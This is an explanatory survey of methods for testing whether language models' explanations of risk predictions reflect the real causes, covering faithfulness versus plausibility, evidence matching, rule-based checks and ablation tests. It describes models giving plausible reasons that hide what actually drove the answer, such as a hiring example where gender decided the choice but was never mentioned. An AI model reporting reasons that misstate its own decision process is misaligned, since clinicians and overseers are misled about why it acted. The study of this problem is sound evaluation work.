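# Testing whether a language model's explanations match the real causes of its risk predictions

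## Risk predictions, explanations and what faithfulness means

A language model is a program that learns from large amounts of text how to continue a given text. People increasingly use such models as risk classifiers. The model receives a description of a patient, a loan applicant or a machine, and returns a class, such as high or low risk, or a probability of harm. Hospitals and banks have used statistical scores for this purpose for decades, but a language model also gives reasons in ordinary prose, which a doctor can compare with the patient's chart. This explanation is generated text too, and nothing in the way the model works guarantees that the reasons it gives are the ones that produced the answer.

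### What goes in and what comes out

*TRIAGE* (Jang, Chu and colleagues, 2026), a system for predicting death and sepsis in hospital patients, defines the task formally. The input is a list of measurements, each with a time, a value and a variable name, plus fixed attributes such as age and gender. The output is a probability for each possible outcome and an explanation grounded in the patient's record.

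In practice, the record goes into the prompt as text. The prompts in *Interpretable Probability Estimation with LLMs via Shapley Reconstruction* (2026) are fairly typical. The model takes the role of a medical risk expert or a loan-risk analyst, receives the person's details, and has to estimate the probability of heart disease, a stroke or a default. It must write a short explanation and then a single number between 0 and 1.

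A stated number is only one way to get a score. Before a model writes its next token (a word or piece of a word), it computes a raw score for every token it could write. If *a* is the raw score for the token that stands for HIGH and *b* the raw score for LOW, then

P(HIGH) = exp(*a*) / (exp(*a*) + exp(*b*)).

Jang and colleagues get their risk scores this way. So does *From Many to Meaningful* (2026), which screens patient records for chronic kidney disease by comparing the probabilities of the label tokens. Many models don't expose these probabilities, but a tester can instead run the same prompt repeatedly and count how often each answer appears. In one experiment, Jang and colleagues used the share of ten sampled responses that predicted death as the risk score.

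Counting makes sense because the same model can give different answers and different explanations for an identical input, as Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Plausible to Actionable*. The three kinds of score may also disagree, so anyone testing an explanation has to decide first which score it is supposed to explain.

### Before the answer, after it, or from another model

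It matters a good deal when the explanation gets written. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a doctoral thesis, expresses the possible orders as formulas, in which "~" means "is drawn from". If the answer comes first:

answer ~ p(answer | case), then explanation ~ p(explanation | case, answer).

By the time the first word of this explanation appears, the answer is already on the page. The explanation may describe the causes of the answer correctly, but it cannot have been one of them. Researchers call it a post-hoc explanation. If the explanation comes first:

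explanation ~ p(explanation | case), then answer ~ p(answer | case, explanation).

In chain-of-thought prompting, the model writes out its explanation in steps before it concludes. It then reads that explanation when it answers, so the explanation can influence the answer. But the model still reads the case too, and may use parts of it that the explanation leaves out. Herrewijnen and colleagues note that asking for reasons first can also change the decision itself, and Jang and colleagues found that it pushes risk scores towards the extremes. Sun also lists a joint arrangement, in which one model learns to produce the explanation and the prediction together, but a model that writes one token at a time still has to put one of them first.

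When one model both predicts a risk and explains its prediction, the result is a self-explanation. Other systems split these jobs. In *Language Models as Interfaces, Not Oracles*, Bateni and Abdolali (2026) built one for children with suspected appendicitis. A language model reads the clinical note and extracts variables such as temperature and white-cell count. A fixed set of rules discards impossible values, like a temperature above 42 °C. XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees, then computes the risk, and the language model writes a report around that score, which it did not compute. Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) observe in *Consistent but Miscalibrated* that language models are increasingly used this way, to explain another system's output after the fact.

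The split lets engineers examine the predictor separately with ordinary statistical tools, but it does not make the report faithful. Herrewijnen and colleagues warn that a language model describing another system's output may over-interpret it, leave things out or invent causes.

Commercial models can combine all of this in a single reply. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* describes models that produce internal reasoning tokens before they respond. Anthropic hides the equivalent text by default on Claude 5 and later models and offers a summary on request. For the earlier Claude 4 models, that summary is written by a different model from the one answering the question, according to Anthropic's *Extended thinking*. So a hospital that asks for a label followed by reasons may receive a post-hoc explanation of an answer produced by reasoning that nobody at the hospital has seen, and a different model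 may have written any summary of that reasoning.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguished two qualities that earlier research had often conflated. An explanation is faithful to the extent that it accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction, and plausible to the extent that it convinces people. Most later work cites these definitions, although Jacovi and Goldberg coined neither term. A faithful explanation of a risk classifier's prediction reports what actually determined that prediction.

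An explanation can easily be plausible without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a component that learns to write explanations by imitating human ones. Its training rewards text that resembles what a person would write about the case, regardless of how the prediction was made. In their other example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, reads the explanation, and believes that it reflects the model's reasoning. They argue that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome here, because an implausible one would at least make the judge suspicious.

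Their rules for testing follow from the definitions. People should not rate faithfulness, because anyone who could tell whether an explanation matched the model's reasoning would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Tests also should not rely on gold labels, the answers that a dataset records as correct, because an explanation can accurately describe the causes of a wrong prediction.

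Jacovi and Goldberg also reject the idea that an explanation must be faithful if it helps its users. They imagine a system that highlights the supposedly important words in a text, but actually highlights random content words when its prediction is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users accept the predictions with sensible-looking highlights, reject the others and make better decisions, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the system made its predictions. The example is extreme, but any link between good-looking explanations and correct answers would have some of the same effect.

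They also proposed asking how faithful explanations are for a given model and task, or for a given region of inputs, instead of seeking a yes-or-no verdict. An explanation is much simpler than the process it describes, so it loses information and will mislead for some input. A test that failed explanations for a single exception would therefore fail them all. A hospital might find a classifier's explanations good enough for patients with typical symptoms but useless for the rest.

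### An invented chest-pain case

This example and its numbers are invented. A language model receives the record of a patient with chest pain, labels the patient HIGH or LOW risk, and gives an explanation. Over many runs, it answers HIGH 80% of the time. The record contains four concepts, or pieces of information that a tester can change separately: the ECG finding (from the electrical trace of the heart), age, cholesterol level, and arrival by ambulance. The tester counts how often the explanations cite each concept, then changes one concept at a time, leaving the rest of the record unchanged, and measures the HIGH rate again.

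| Concept | Explanations that cite it | HIGH rate after altering it | Change from 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECG finding | 95% | 70% | −10 points |
| Age | 80% | 75% | −5 points |
| Cholesterol | 40% | 80% | 0 |
| Arrival by ambulance | 0% | 30% | −50 points |

The explanations are highly plausible. *Scoring systems for the triage and assessment of short-term cardiovascular risk* describes the HEART score, a checklist for chest pain based on the patient's history, ECG, age, risk factors and troponin (a blood marker of heart damage). An explanation based on the ECG and age is therefore close to what a cardiologist would write. But the concept with by far the largest effect on the label appears in none of the explanations, and cholesterol, which 40% of them cite, has no measurable effect.

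A clinician who relies on such an explanation will check the ECG and the age, find that both are described correctly, and accept a label that depends mostly on how the patient reached the hospital. If an otherwise identical patient comes by taxi, the model will output LOW in 70% of runs, and the clinician will have no warning that the label changed because of the taxi.

A real model has shown this pattern. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5, now an old model, which of two candidates was better qualified to be a nurse. Across 100 trials, it chose the woman 74% of the time. Its explanations cited traits and skills in 85% of cases, age in 62% and gender in none. The researchers then swapped the candidates' genders and changed nothing else. If gender had played no part, the model should have kept choosing the same candidate. Instead, it chose the other candidate,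 now a woman, in 70% of trials, and its explanations still never mentioned gender.

### Accuracy, consistency and truth to documents

Several other virtues are easy to mistake for faithfulness. One is accuracy, which is agreement with the gold label. Language models can do well on it. *Large language models approach clinician performance in ESC cardiovascular risk stratification* (Ferreira Santos, de Brito Duarte and colleagues, 2026) reports results near those of clinicians on written cases. But a correct prediction can come with an unfaithful explanation. If the invented patient really was having a heart attack, HIGH was the right answer, but the explanation was still unfaithful. If the model had written that it based its answer on the ambulance, a cardiologist would have thought little of the reasoning, but the explanation would have been much more faithful.

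A model's high accuracy may even come from a concept its explanation doesn't mention. Sicker people are more likely to call an ambulance, so a model that relies on ambulance arrival could do well on a test set and badly at a hospital where most patients arrive by car. In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, Bolla, Deb Purkayastha and Nandi (2026) compare this kind of success to that of a medical student who has memorised that confused elderly patients usually have delirium. The student scores well until a case depends on a subtle ECG finding.

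Answer consistency is the share of repeated runs on the same input that give the same answer, which is 80% in the invented case. Even if it rose to 100% and the model gave the same explanation about the ECG every time, the ambulance could still be what decides the label. Repeated runs on the same input can show that a model's answers are stable, but they don't identify what causes those answers.

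In research on language models, "faithful" also commonly describes an answer that sticks to the documents the user supplied. *Faithfulness vs. Safety* (Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues, 2026) uses the word this way. The researchers took clinical questions with the trial reports that answer them, and replaced the real treatment throughout with a nonsense word, an unrelated medicine, a household object or a poison. Nine models mostly accepted the altered evidence and drew confident conclusions from it, even when the replacement was heroin or mustard gas. Those answers were very faithful to the documents, which is what worried the researchers. This kind of faithfulness is separate from whether an explanation reports what caused the model's prediction, since a model can stick closely to a patient's record and still misreport which line of it determined the prediction.

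### Why every test is indirect

Asking a model why it answered HIGH only produces another explanation. Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that a model generates its self-explanation by the same process as its prediction, without access to information about how that process ran, so it cannot look up what caused the prediction.

Looking inside the model is difficult. Outsiders cannot inspect many commercial systems at all, and Matton and colleagues designed their method for a tester who sees only sampled answers. With an open model, a tester can read every internal number, but the numbers have no labels such as "age" or "ambulance". Rizzo, Veneri and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning models explanations as interpretations of evidence*, add that different internal routes can lead to the same output. A classifier might tell zebras from salmon by stripes and gills, or by savannas and rivers,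 and give the same correct answers either way.

They also recount how later experiments disproved researchers' common assumption that a large attention weight is a sign that a word was important to the output. Many language models compute these weights, which govern how much each part of the text contributes at a given step.

So testers change something and watch what happens, and what they conclude depends on assumptions. Jacovi and Goldberg found three of these underneath the tests of their day:

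- Two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process.
- On similar inputs, a model makes similar decisions if and only if its reasoning is similar.
- Some parts of the input matter more than others, and their contributions are independent.

They did not claim that these assumptions hold, and language models give reason to doubt all of them. Herrewijnen and colleagues note that models can give different answers in identical runs, change a prediction when someone removes a comma, and fall back on information learned in training when the relevant words are missing. Independence can also fail in the chest-pain case. The ECG finding might matter a great deal for patients who come by ambulance and hardly at all for the others, in which case no single number would describe its importance.

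Parcalabescu and Frank (2023) argue in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* that existing tests measure whether a model's outputs are consistent with one another, rather than whether its explanations are faithful. Consistency is necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient, because the model might produce the answer and the explanation through different computations even when the two are fully consistent.

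This seems right as a point about mechanism, but it weakens a safety test less than it might appear to, because much of what a clinician needs to know is about the model's behaviour. Enough runs can show whether the label changes when the ambulance is removed from the record, whatever happens inside the network. If the label changes and the explanations never mention the ambulance, they have left out something that determined the prediction. Passing the test is weaker evidence, because explanations that name every influential concept in the experiment may still misdescribe how the model combined them.

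## Comparing explanations with the labelled task

Most risk datasets record a gold label for every case, and in some, experts have also marked the passages that support it. A tester can compare explanations with both without running the model again. Jacovi and Goldberg rightly warned against judging faithfulness by gold labels, but these comparisons still reveal some bad explanations. When a written rule determines the label, they can also show that a model's reasons contradict its own answer.

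### Matching the reasons with marked evidence

Suppose annotators mark a set *E* of concepts as the evidence in a case, and the model's explanation cites a set *C*. Then

precision = |*C* ∩ *E*| / |*C*| and recall = |*C* ∩ *E*| / |*E*|.

Precision is the share of the cited reasons that the annotators also marked. Recall is the share of the marked evidence that the explanation cites. An explanation that cites the entire record has perfect recall and poor precision, so researchers often report F1, the harmonic mean of the two, which is high only when both precision and recall are high.

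*Overview of the CLPsych 2024 Shared Task* (Chim, Tsakalidis and colleagues, 2024) describes a competition built on this idea. Fifteen teams used language models, often combined with other methods, to find evidence of suicide risk in 162 Reddit posts by 125 people. Experts had already rated each person's risk as low, moderate or severe, and two graduate students in clinical psychology marked the phrases that supported the rating. After training, the students agreed almost completely on the 13 posts they both annotated (F1 of 0.96).

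A system may highlight a slightly longer phrase than the annotator did, so the organisers didn't require exact matches. They used BERTScore, which measures how similar two phrases are by comparing a language model's numerical representations of their words. If *H* is the set of highlighted phrases and *R*(*e*, *h*) is the recall version of BERTScore, then

recall = (1/|*E*|) × Σ over *e* in *E* of [max over *h* in *H* of *R*(*e*, *h*)].

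Each marked phrase gets a score for its similarity to the closest highlighted phrase, and recall is the average of these scores. Precision is calculated the same way, except that each highlighted phrase is compared with the marked phrases.

Precision ranged from 0.888 to 0.917, and every team but one had a recall between 0.850 and 0.944. These scores were high and close together partly because the measure is lenient about length, so the organisers also reported recall with a penalty for highlighting more text than the annotators had. Two teams tied on ordinary recall at 0.910, but with the penalty one fell to 0.742 and the other to 0.197, which suggests that the second had highlighted around five times as much text as the annotators.

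A bigger problem with using these numbers to measure faithfulness is that the organisers gave every system the expert's risk rating in advance. The systems searched for evidence to support that rating, so there was no model prediction to explain. The team with the highest recall mostly picked its sentences with a small classifier and used a large language model only when it needed more. Chim and colleagues themselves warn that neither the highlights nor the summaries explain a person's suicide risk.

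*Beyond Risk Prediction* (Hu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent system that does predict the risk itself. Its dataset has 1,635 labelled posts by 153 people, in four classes from "Indicator" to "Attempt". The system's risk predictions reached an F1 of 0.8088, averaged over the classes in proportion to their size. On a separate set of held-out posts, its evidence phrases reached an F1 of 0.7605.

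Those scores are respectable, but different models produce the two outputs. One group of models predicts the risk, and another model picks phrases from around suicide-related keywords. A fixed rule makes the outputs agree in one respect by reporting no evidence when the predicted class is Indicator. In cross-validation, the risk models wrongly chose Indicator for 37 posts, and in such cases the rule deletes any evidence the other model found. Replacing the phrase picker with a completely different one would leave every risk prediction unchanged, so the highlighted phrases cannot have determined the predictions.

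Even when a single model writes both the label and the explanation, the explanation can match an expert's evidence perfectly and still leave out a major cause of the label. In the invented chest-pain case, suppose a cardiologist marks the ECG finding and the patient's age as the evidence for HIGH. The model's explanation cites exactly those two, so precision and recall are both 1. But it leaves out the ambulance arrival, which affects the label far more than either. An explanation that cited only the ambulance arrival would score zero on both measures, although it would describe much more accurately why the model chose the label.

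The formulas compare the model's explanations with what the cardiologist marked as relevant, so they don't measure what affected the model's predictions. If developers trained the model to score well on this test, it would learn to leave the ambulance out of its explanations, but it could still use the ambulance in its predictions.

The test sometimes penalises an explanation correctly, but only by luck. When the explanation also cites cholesterol, which has no effect on this model, precision falls to 2/3. If the cardiologist had also marked cholesterol, the same explanation would have received a perfect score.

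### Whether the explanation supports the label

A tester can also ignore the experts' evidence and check whether the explanation fits the model's own label. If a model describes a normal ECG and a young, well patient but then answers HIGH, its explanation doesn't support its answer, whatever the gold label is.

Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith (2020), in *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales*, examined whether a model's labels and explanations are connected inside the model as well as in their content. They trained T5, a small language model by today's standards, to answer commonsense questions and judge whether one sentence follows from another, producing a label and an explanation together. One question was what people eating a hamburger with friends are trying to do. The right answer was "have fun", and the human explanation was that a hamburger with friends usually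 indicates a good time. The researchers worried that a model trained on such data could learn to imitate the explanations and predict the labels equally well without using shared information for both.

The first test adds increasing amounts of random noise to the model's numerical representation of the input. If the labels start to change while the explanations stay sensible, or the other way round, the two cannot be strongly connected. On one set of commonsense questions, accuracy fell most steeply as the noise variance rose from 15 to 20, and the explanations became least useful at 20. At that level, the model answered the hamburger question with fragments of the question and explained that a hamburger is a hamburger.

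For the second test, they deleted the words that mattered most to the label and retrained the model. This made its explanations worse than deleting random words did. Deleting the words that mattered most to the explanation also made the labels worse than random deletions did.

T5 passed both tests on all three datasets. Wiegreffe and colleagues call these properties necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness. The noise test seems particularly easy to pass, because enough noise will ruin any output. Two unrelated programs given the same garbled text would also fail at about the same noise level.

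The word-deletion test is harder to pass by accident, but an explanation can still pass it without mentioning a real cause of the prediction. For example, an ambulance arrival might raise the chance of HIGH and also lead the model to describe the ECG in more alarming terms. Deleting the words about the ambulance would then change both the prediction and the explanation, as the test requires, even though the explanation never mentioned the ambulance.

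A cruder problem is that the easiest way to support a label is to repeat it. "This patient is HIGH risk because the danger of a heart attack is high" agrees perfectly with the answer and gives no reason for it. Chan, Nie and colleagues (2022), in *FRAME*, examined measures that score an explanation by how much it helps an observer guess the model's label:

score = accuracy with the case and the explanation − accuracy with the case alone.

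A measure of consistency with a label should give the bare label its top score, because nothing can be more consistent with the label. Chan and colleagues used this to check existing measures. If a measure doesn't rank the bare label first, something else must be affecting its scores, such as what the observer already knew. The existing measures could not pass all three of the researchers' checks. The researchers attributed this to the observers, which were language models with knowledge from earlier training that affected the results.

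This check is sensible, but it means that a measure working as intended gives its highest score to an empty explanation. Researchers who study simulatability call this label leakage and try to correct for it.

Requiring an explanation to be enough on its own to identify the label would be too strict in the other direction. Wiegreffe and colleagues trained a model to predict the gold label from human-written explanations without the question. Its accuracy was 97.67% on the sentence pairs, where annotators were told to write self-contained explanations. On the harder set of commonsense questions, its accuracy was 68.63%, rising to 80.84% when it was also given the question. The lower score doesn't necessarily mean the annotators reasoned badly, because they were writing for readers who had the question in front of them, as a doctor reading a risk explanation has the chart.

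### When a rule fixes the label

A patient either has a heart attack or doesn't, but the outcome doesn't come with a list of the facts that should have predicted it. Machinery safety is different. ISO 13849-1, the international standard published as ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2023), deals with the safety-related parts of control systems, such as a circuit that stops a press when someone opens the guard. Engineers have to decide how reliable such a part must be, and a risk graph in the standard tells them, given three judgements about the hazard:

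- Severity: the harm is slight and normally reversible (S1), or serious, such as an amputation or death (S2).
- Exposure: people are exposed rarely or briefly (F1), or often or for long periods (F2).
- Avoidability: a person can avoid the harm under certain conditions (P1), or can scarcely avoid it (P2).

The answers fix the required performance level, from *a* (least demanding) to *e* (most demanding).

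| Severity | Exposure | Avoidable (P1) | Scarcely avoidable (P2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | F1 | a | b |
| S1 | F2 | b | c |
| S2 | F1 | c | d |
| S2 | F2 | d | e |

Serious harm therefore raises the level by two steps, and frequent exposure and poor avoidability raise it by one step each.

In *Empirical Evaluation of Reasoning LLMs in Machinery Functional Safety Risk Assessment*, Iyenghar (2025) tested six models of that year on this task, including Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 mini. One set of 100 hazard descriptions used the standard's vocabulary. In a second set of 100, a safety engineer described hazards in ordinary workshop language, so the models had to infer how often people were exposed or how easily they could get away. The risk graph determined the gold labels.

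Every model got at least 92% of the first set right when the prompt included the rules. When Iyenghar asked for step-by-step reasoning without supplying the rules, accuracy ranged from 40% for Claude Opus 4.1 to 99% for GPT-5 mini. Several models scored only about 55–60% on the engineer's descriptions when the prompt included neither the rules nor an instruction to reason step by step.

Because the derivation of the label is known, a tester can find the step where an error occurs. For one noise hazard, the correct level was *b*. Given the rules and some similar past cases, DeepSeek's reasoning model answered *b*. When Iyenghar also asked it to reason step by step, it answered *c*. In its written reasoning, the model rated the harm as slight, exposure as frequent and avoidability as poor (S1, F2, P2). It justified P2 by saying that workers might not wear their protective equipment consistently.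 The standard doesn't count that; it bases avoidability on factors such as the machine's speed and how much warning a person gets, so the correct value was P1. Gemini 2.5 Flash made the same mistake on the same hazard. Iyenghar traced many such errors to the past cases in the prompt, some of which contained the phrase "scarcely possible".

Iyenghar argues from results like these that a model's written reasoning is a continuation of text and not genuine inference. The noise hazard is weak evidence for this claim. The reasoning was wrong, but S1, F2 and P2 do give *c*, so the model could have reached the answer by following its written steps, or it could have settled on *c* first and chosen values to fit. The gold label shows that the judgement about avoidability was mistaken, but not whether that judgement caused the answer.

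### A validated model as the standard

Few medical risks follow a table with eight entries, but researchers have validated statistical models of some risks on many patients. *Understanding of Preeclampsia Risk Factors in Large Language Models* (Cristofor, Onicescu and colleagues, 2026) used one for preeclampsia, a dangerous pregnancy disorder involving high blood pressure. The researchers created 129 scenarios by changing one factor at a time in a fictional low-risk pregnancy. Eight language models estimated the probability of preeclampsia requiring delivery before 37 weeks, and the researchers calculated the same risks with the Fetal Medicine Foundation's screening model.

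The researchers used the estimates to work out how strongly each of 22 predictors raised or lowered a model's predicted risk, then compared these effects with the screening model's. Their overall score combines agreement on the direction, relative importance and size of the effects, with 1 as a perfect match. Scores ranged from 0.587 for Grok 4 to 0.815 for Claude Opus 4.5. GPT-5.2 had the direction right for 20 of the 22 predictors and Mistral Large 2 for 11, the number expected from guessing. The models matched the sizes of the effects less well, and even Claude's effects accounted for only 59% of the variation in the screening model's. Each model saw each scenario once, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

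What the researchers call a fidelity score measures how closely the language model's predictions follow the screening model, not whether its explanations are accurate. A language model could score low because it gave blood pressure little weight, and still be faithful if its explanation said so. A model with a high score could also give unfaithful explanations. Claude disagreed with the screening model about the direction of four predictors. If it had explained one of those estimates using the textbook direction, the explanation would have been medically sound but would have misdescribed how Claude made the estimate.

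The study does provide half of a faithfulness test, though. It measured what changes each model's estimate around one reference case. Someone could collect the models' explanations for the same scenarios and compare them with those measurements.

### Right answers and faithful explanations

Both right and wrong answers can have faithful or unfaithful explanations. In the chest-pain case, for example, two patients might both be having a heart attack and have identical records, except that one came by ambulance and the other by taxi. The model might label the first HIGH and the second LOW.

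| | Faithful explanation | Unfaithful explanation |
|---|---|---|
| **Right answer** (ambulance, HIGH) | "HIGH, mainly because the patient came by ambulance" | "HIGH, because of the ECG finding and the patient's age" |
| **Wrong answer** (taxi, LOW) | "LOW, mainly because the patient did not come by ambulance" | "LOW, because the ECG changes are mild" |

A tester can use gold labels to identify which row a case belongs to, but not which column. Evidence marked by a cardiologist is misleading here, because it favours the unfaithful explanation in the top row. Researchers have also measured lower faithfulness for correct answers than for wrong ones.

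The difference matters most in the bottom row, because only the unfaithful explanation gives a doctor a believable reason to send the patient home.

Agreement with labels is still useful. High accuracy is evidence that the predictions will be good on cases like those in the dataset, and a good match with the marked evidence means that the explanations mention facts an expert would want to check. A hospital should want both. If explanations regularly cite findings that aren't in the record, more elaborate tests are of little use until that is fixed.

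### Reasons that contradict the answer

Rule-based labels allow a further check that comes closer to testing faithfulness. If an explanation states all three values for a machine hazard, a tester can look up the risk level the rule assigns to them and compare it with the level the model gave.

Iyenghar's published examples contain an apparent failure of this kind. For another noise hazard, o3-mini's reasoning gives serious harm, infrequent exposure and possible avoidance (S2, F1, P1), which the risk graph maps to *c*, but the model answered *d*. For an electrical hazard, it gave the same three values and correctly answered *c*. Because *d* was the gold label for the noise hazard, the study counts that answer as correct and lists it among the cases where step-by-step reasoning corrected an error. The paper prints a condensed version of the reasoning, so the mismatch may have been introduced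 when the reasoning was shortened. If the mismatch was in the model's original output, measuring accuracy alone would not have revealed it.

A contradiction like this can arise either because the model settled on those three values and then misapplied the table, or because the values had little to do with the answer. In both cases the explanation fails to account for the answer, and an engineer who cited it in a safety file to justify level *d* would be citing an argument for level *c*. To find out which happened, a tester would have to change the exposure or the avoidability in the description and see whether the answer changed.

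The check compares the model's reasons with the model's own answer, so it needs no gold label, and a factory could run it on new hazards that no expert has assessed. It works only if the explanation states every input to the rule. If the model writes only that injuries could be serious but workers can usually step away, the exposure is missing, and the stated values fit both *c* and *d*.

Passing this test proves much less than failing it, because a model that picked its answer first could easily find values to match. Two combinations of values lead to each of *b*, *c* and *d*, and one leads to each of *a* and *e*.

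Even so, evaluators sometimes collect the ratings and explanations needed for such a check but don't compare them. Patil, Tao and Gedhu (2025), in *Evaluating LLM Reasoning for Suicide Screening with the Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale*, had five language models rate 1,200 Reddit posts from 0 to 6. The prompt tied each level from 1 to 6 to a screening question and asked the models for their reasoning on every question. Claude 3 Sonnet was the most accurate, at 73.31%. But all the metrics in the study's evaluation plan score the final rating. The researchers could also have checked whether each rating matched the most severe question that the model's reasoning answered with yes.

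Iyenghar recommends a design that removes this kind of contradiction. The language model extracts the three values from the description, and ordinary software uses them to look up the level. An explanation that cites the three values for the level is then faithful, because they determine it. The design still doesn't explain why the model read a description as P2 when an engineer would have read it as P1, and most of the errors in Iyenghar's examples began with a judgement of that kind.

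## Changing the input and checking whether the cited reasons mattered

When an explanation attributes a HIGH label to the ECG, a tester can check it by editing the ECG in the record and running the model again. If the ECG determined the label, the model's answer should change. This test doesn't require a gold label. The simplest edit is ablation, in which the tester removes a concept, leaves the rest of the record unchanged, and measures how much the prediction changes.

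### Removing the cited evidence, or everything else

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, turned ablation into two measures that researchers still use. Let *x* be the case, *C* the evidence that the explanation cites, and *ŷ* the label the model gave when it saw the whole case. Then

comprehensiveness = P(*ŷ* | *x*) − P(*ŷ* | *x* without *C*)

sufficiency = P(*ŷ* | *x*) − P(*ŷ* | *C* alone).

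Comprehensiveness is the drop in the label's probability when the tester deletes the cited evidence. A large drop means that the evidence mattered, and a negative value means that the model became more confident without it. Sufficiency is the drop when the tester deletes everything except the cited evidence. Unlike comprehensiveness, a small drop is better, because it means that the model gives the label nearly the same probability from the cited evidence alone.

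In the chest-pain case, suppose the tester deletes both the ECG finding and the age, and the HIGH rate falls from 80% to 65%. When the tester gives the model only those two facts, it answers HIGH 25% of the time. An explanation that cites the ECG and the age then has a comprehensiveness of 0.15 (0.80 − 0.65) and a sufficiency of 0.55 (0.80 − 0.25). The model still answers HIGH most of the time without the cited facts, and it usually doesn't answer HIGH when given only those facts.

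Whether 0.15 is small depends on how much deleting any words would lower the probability, so DeYoung and colleagues also deleted random words. On film reviews, random deletions lowered the probability of the label by 0.058, averaged over several amounts of deleted text. They also tested LIME, a method that estimates each word's influence by running the model on many altered texts. Deleting the words LIME picked lowered the probability by 0.187. Words with large attention weights matched the evidence people had marked better than LIME's words did, but deleting them lowered the probability by only 0.129.

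### Asking a model to redact its own reasons

Both formulas need a probability, but many chat models return only text. They may also refuse to guess when crucial information is missing. In *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024) used such refusals to test explanations. They asked a model to redact the most important words in a film review so that nobody could tell whether the review was positive or negative. In a fresh session, they gave the same model the redacted review and allowed it to answer "unknown". The explanation passed if the model gave that answer and failed if it still classified the review as positive, because the redacted words had then not been necessary.

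The researchers tested two other forms of explanation in a similar way. In one, the model listed the important words and the researchers masked them. In the other, the model made a small edit that was supposed to reverse its answer, and the researchers checked whether it did.

The models were versions of Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral that are now obsolete, so the pattern in the results is more interesting than the scores. On film reviews, the most faithful form of explanation was the reversing edit for Llama 2, the word list for Mistral and the redacted text for Falcon 40B. The largest Llama 2 model's word lists were faithful on two other tasks but not on film reviews. A hospital that found one model's explanations faithful on one task would therefore have had little reason to expect the same from another model or on another task.

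This test has two gaps as a safety check. First, a model could pass by redacting the whole text, although Madsen and colleagues did not see this happen. Second, they discarded every case that the model had classified wrongly, because an edit that reverses the classification is hard to interpret when the original classification was wrong. A hospital would particularly want to test the explanations of those cases.

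### When the edited text is unnatural

Ablation can mislead because the model's output may change in response to the damaged text rather than the missing information. The problem is worst for sufficiency tests, which usually delete most of the text. DeYoung and colleagues tested sufficiency on a set of sentence pairs in *ERASER* that average only 16 tokens. When they kept only the words with the largest attention weights, the label's probability fell by 0.583 on average, compared with 0.487 for words kept at random. A few words from such a short text hardly make a sentence, so a large drop may reflect the broken text as much as the choice of words.

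Medical records are harder to test this way because missing information can be informative. For example, doctors routinely order an ECG for chest pain. If a tester deletes the result, the model may treat the gap as a sign that the doctor saw no need for the test, and lower its risk estimate. The drop would then measure the effect of an unusual record rather than how much the original prediction depended on the ECG result.

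Madsen and colleagues replaced words with a visible marker instead of deleting them, and told the model that the marker would appear. They argued that the marker didn't distort the model's answers, because results were similar whether the researchers or the model inserted it. This argument seems weak, because both versions put the same marker into the text, so the results could be similar even if the marker distorted the answers every time.

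Replacing a value with another realistic one avoids the gap. *DeVisE* (Zurdo Tagliabue, Oss Boll and colleagues, 2025) did this with the admission notes of 1,001 intensive-care patients. The researchers changed one variable at a time, for instance raising a heart rate from 89 to 120, and produced 166,731 counterfactual inputs. Language models predicted death and length of stay from the original and edited inputs. The researchers measured how far the predicted probabilities moved, how often the label flipped, and whether the risk moved in the direction implied by the new value's severity.

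Replacing a value can still make a record contradict itself. A note may describe a comfortable patient with normal vital signs a few lines below the new heart rate of 120. Partly to isolate each variable's effect from the surrounding text, Zurdo Tagliabue and colleagues repeated the tests on short template notes that contained only the variables of interest. They tested predictions, not explanations, but a tester would need these kinds of measurements to check a claim such as "high risk because of the fast heart rate".

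### When either of two reasons is enough

Ablation can also miss a cause when another finding has the same effect. For example, a different model might give a 70% probability of HIGH if the record contains an abnormal ECG or a raised troponin, and 10% if it contains neither. Having both adds nothing, but old age adds 20 points. An old patient with both findings gets 90%, and removing either finding alone doesn't change that.

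| Cited evidence | HIGH without it | Comprehensiveness | HIGH with it alone | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECG | 90% | 0 | 70% | 0.20 |
| Troponin | 90% | 0 | 70% | 0.20 |
| Age | 70% | 0.20 | 30% | 0.60 |
| ECG and troponin | 30% | 0.60 | 70% | 0.20 |

Removing either the ECG or the troponin alone does not change the label, because the other still supports it. Philosophers call such an outcome overdetermined. A tester who removed one concept at a time would conclude that neither mattered and that the model relied on age, even though the two findings together account for 60 of the 90 points.

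The two measures in the table also disagree. An explanation that cites age scores higher on comprehensiveness than one that cites the ECG, but lower on sufficiency. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) proves that such reversals can occur and traces them to an ambiguity in the explanation. "Because of the ECG" might mean that the prediction depends on the ECG, or that the ECG is enough to support it. In the example, the first claim is false and the second is largely true. A doctor who suspects a faulty ECG needs to know that the first is false, because correcting the reading would not change the label.

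Shanklin and colleagues discuss American lenders, which must tell applicants the principal reasons for refusing them credit. If a scoring model applies a penalty when either of two factors is bad, and both are bad, replacing one leaves the penalty in place. A test that changes one factor at a time therefore attributes the penalty to neither, and a lender that chose its reasons this way could omit both from the refusal notice.

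Interactions can also make individual effects too large. In another of their examples, a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit raise the risk score by 4 points, but only when they occur together. Correcting either factor removes all 4 points, so the individual effects add up to 8 points, twice what the pair contributes.

Keeping only one reason at a time doesn't show which one caused the prediction either. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a minimal example from research on the inside of models. Two components each copy the input, and the output is 1 if either component is 1. The output is the same whether one component is kept or both are. The paper recommends reporting that either pathway suffices instead of picking one. Similarly, a faithful explanation for the old patient would be that either the ECG or the troponin would have been enough.

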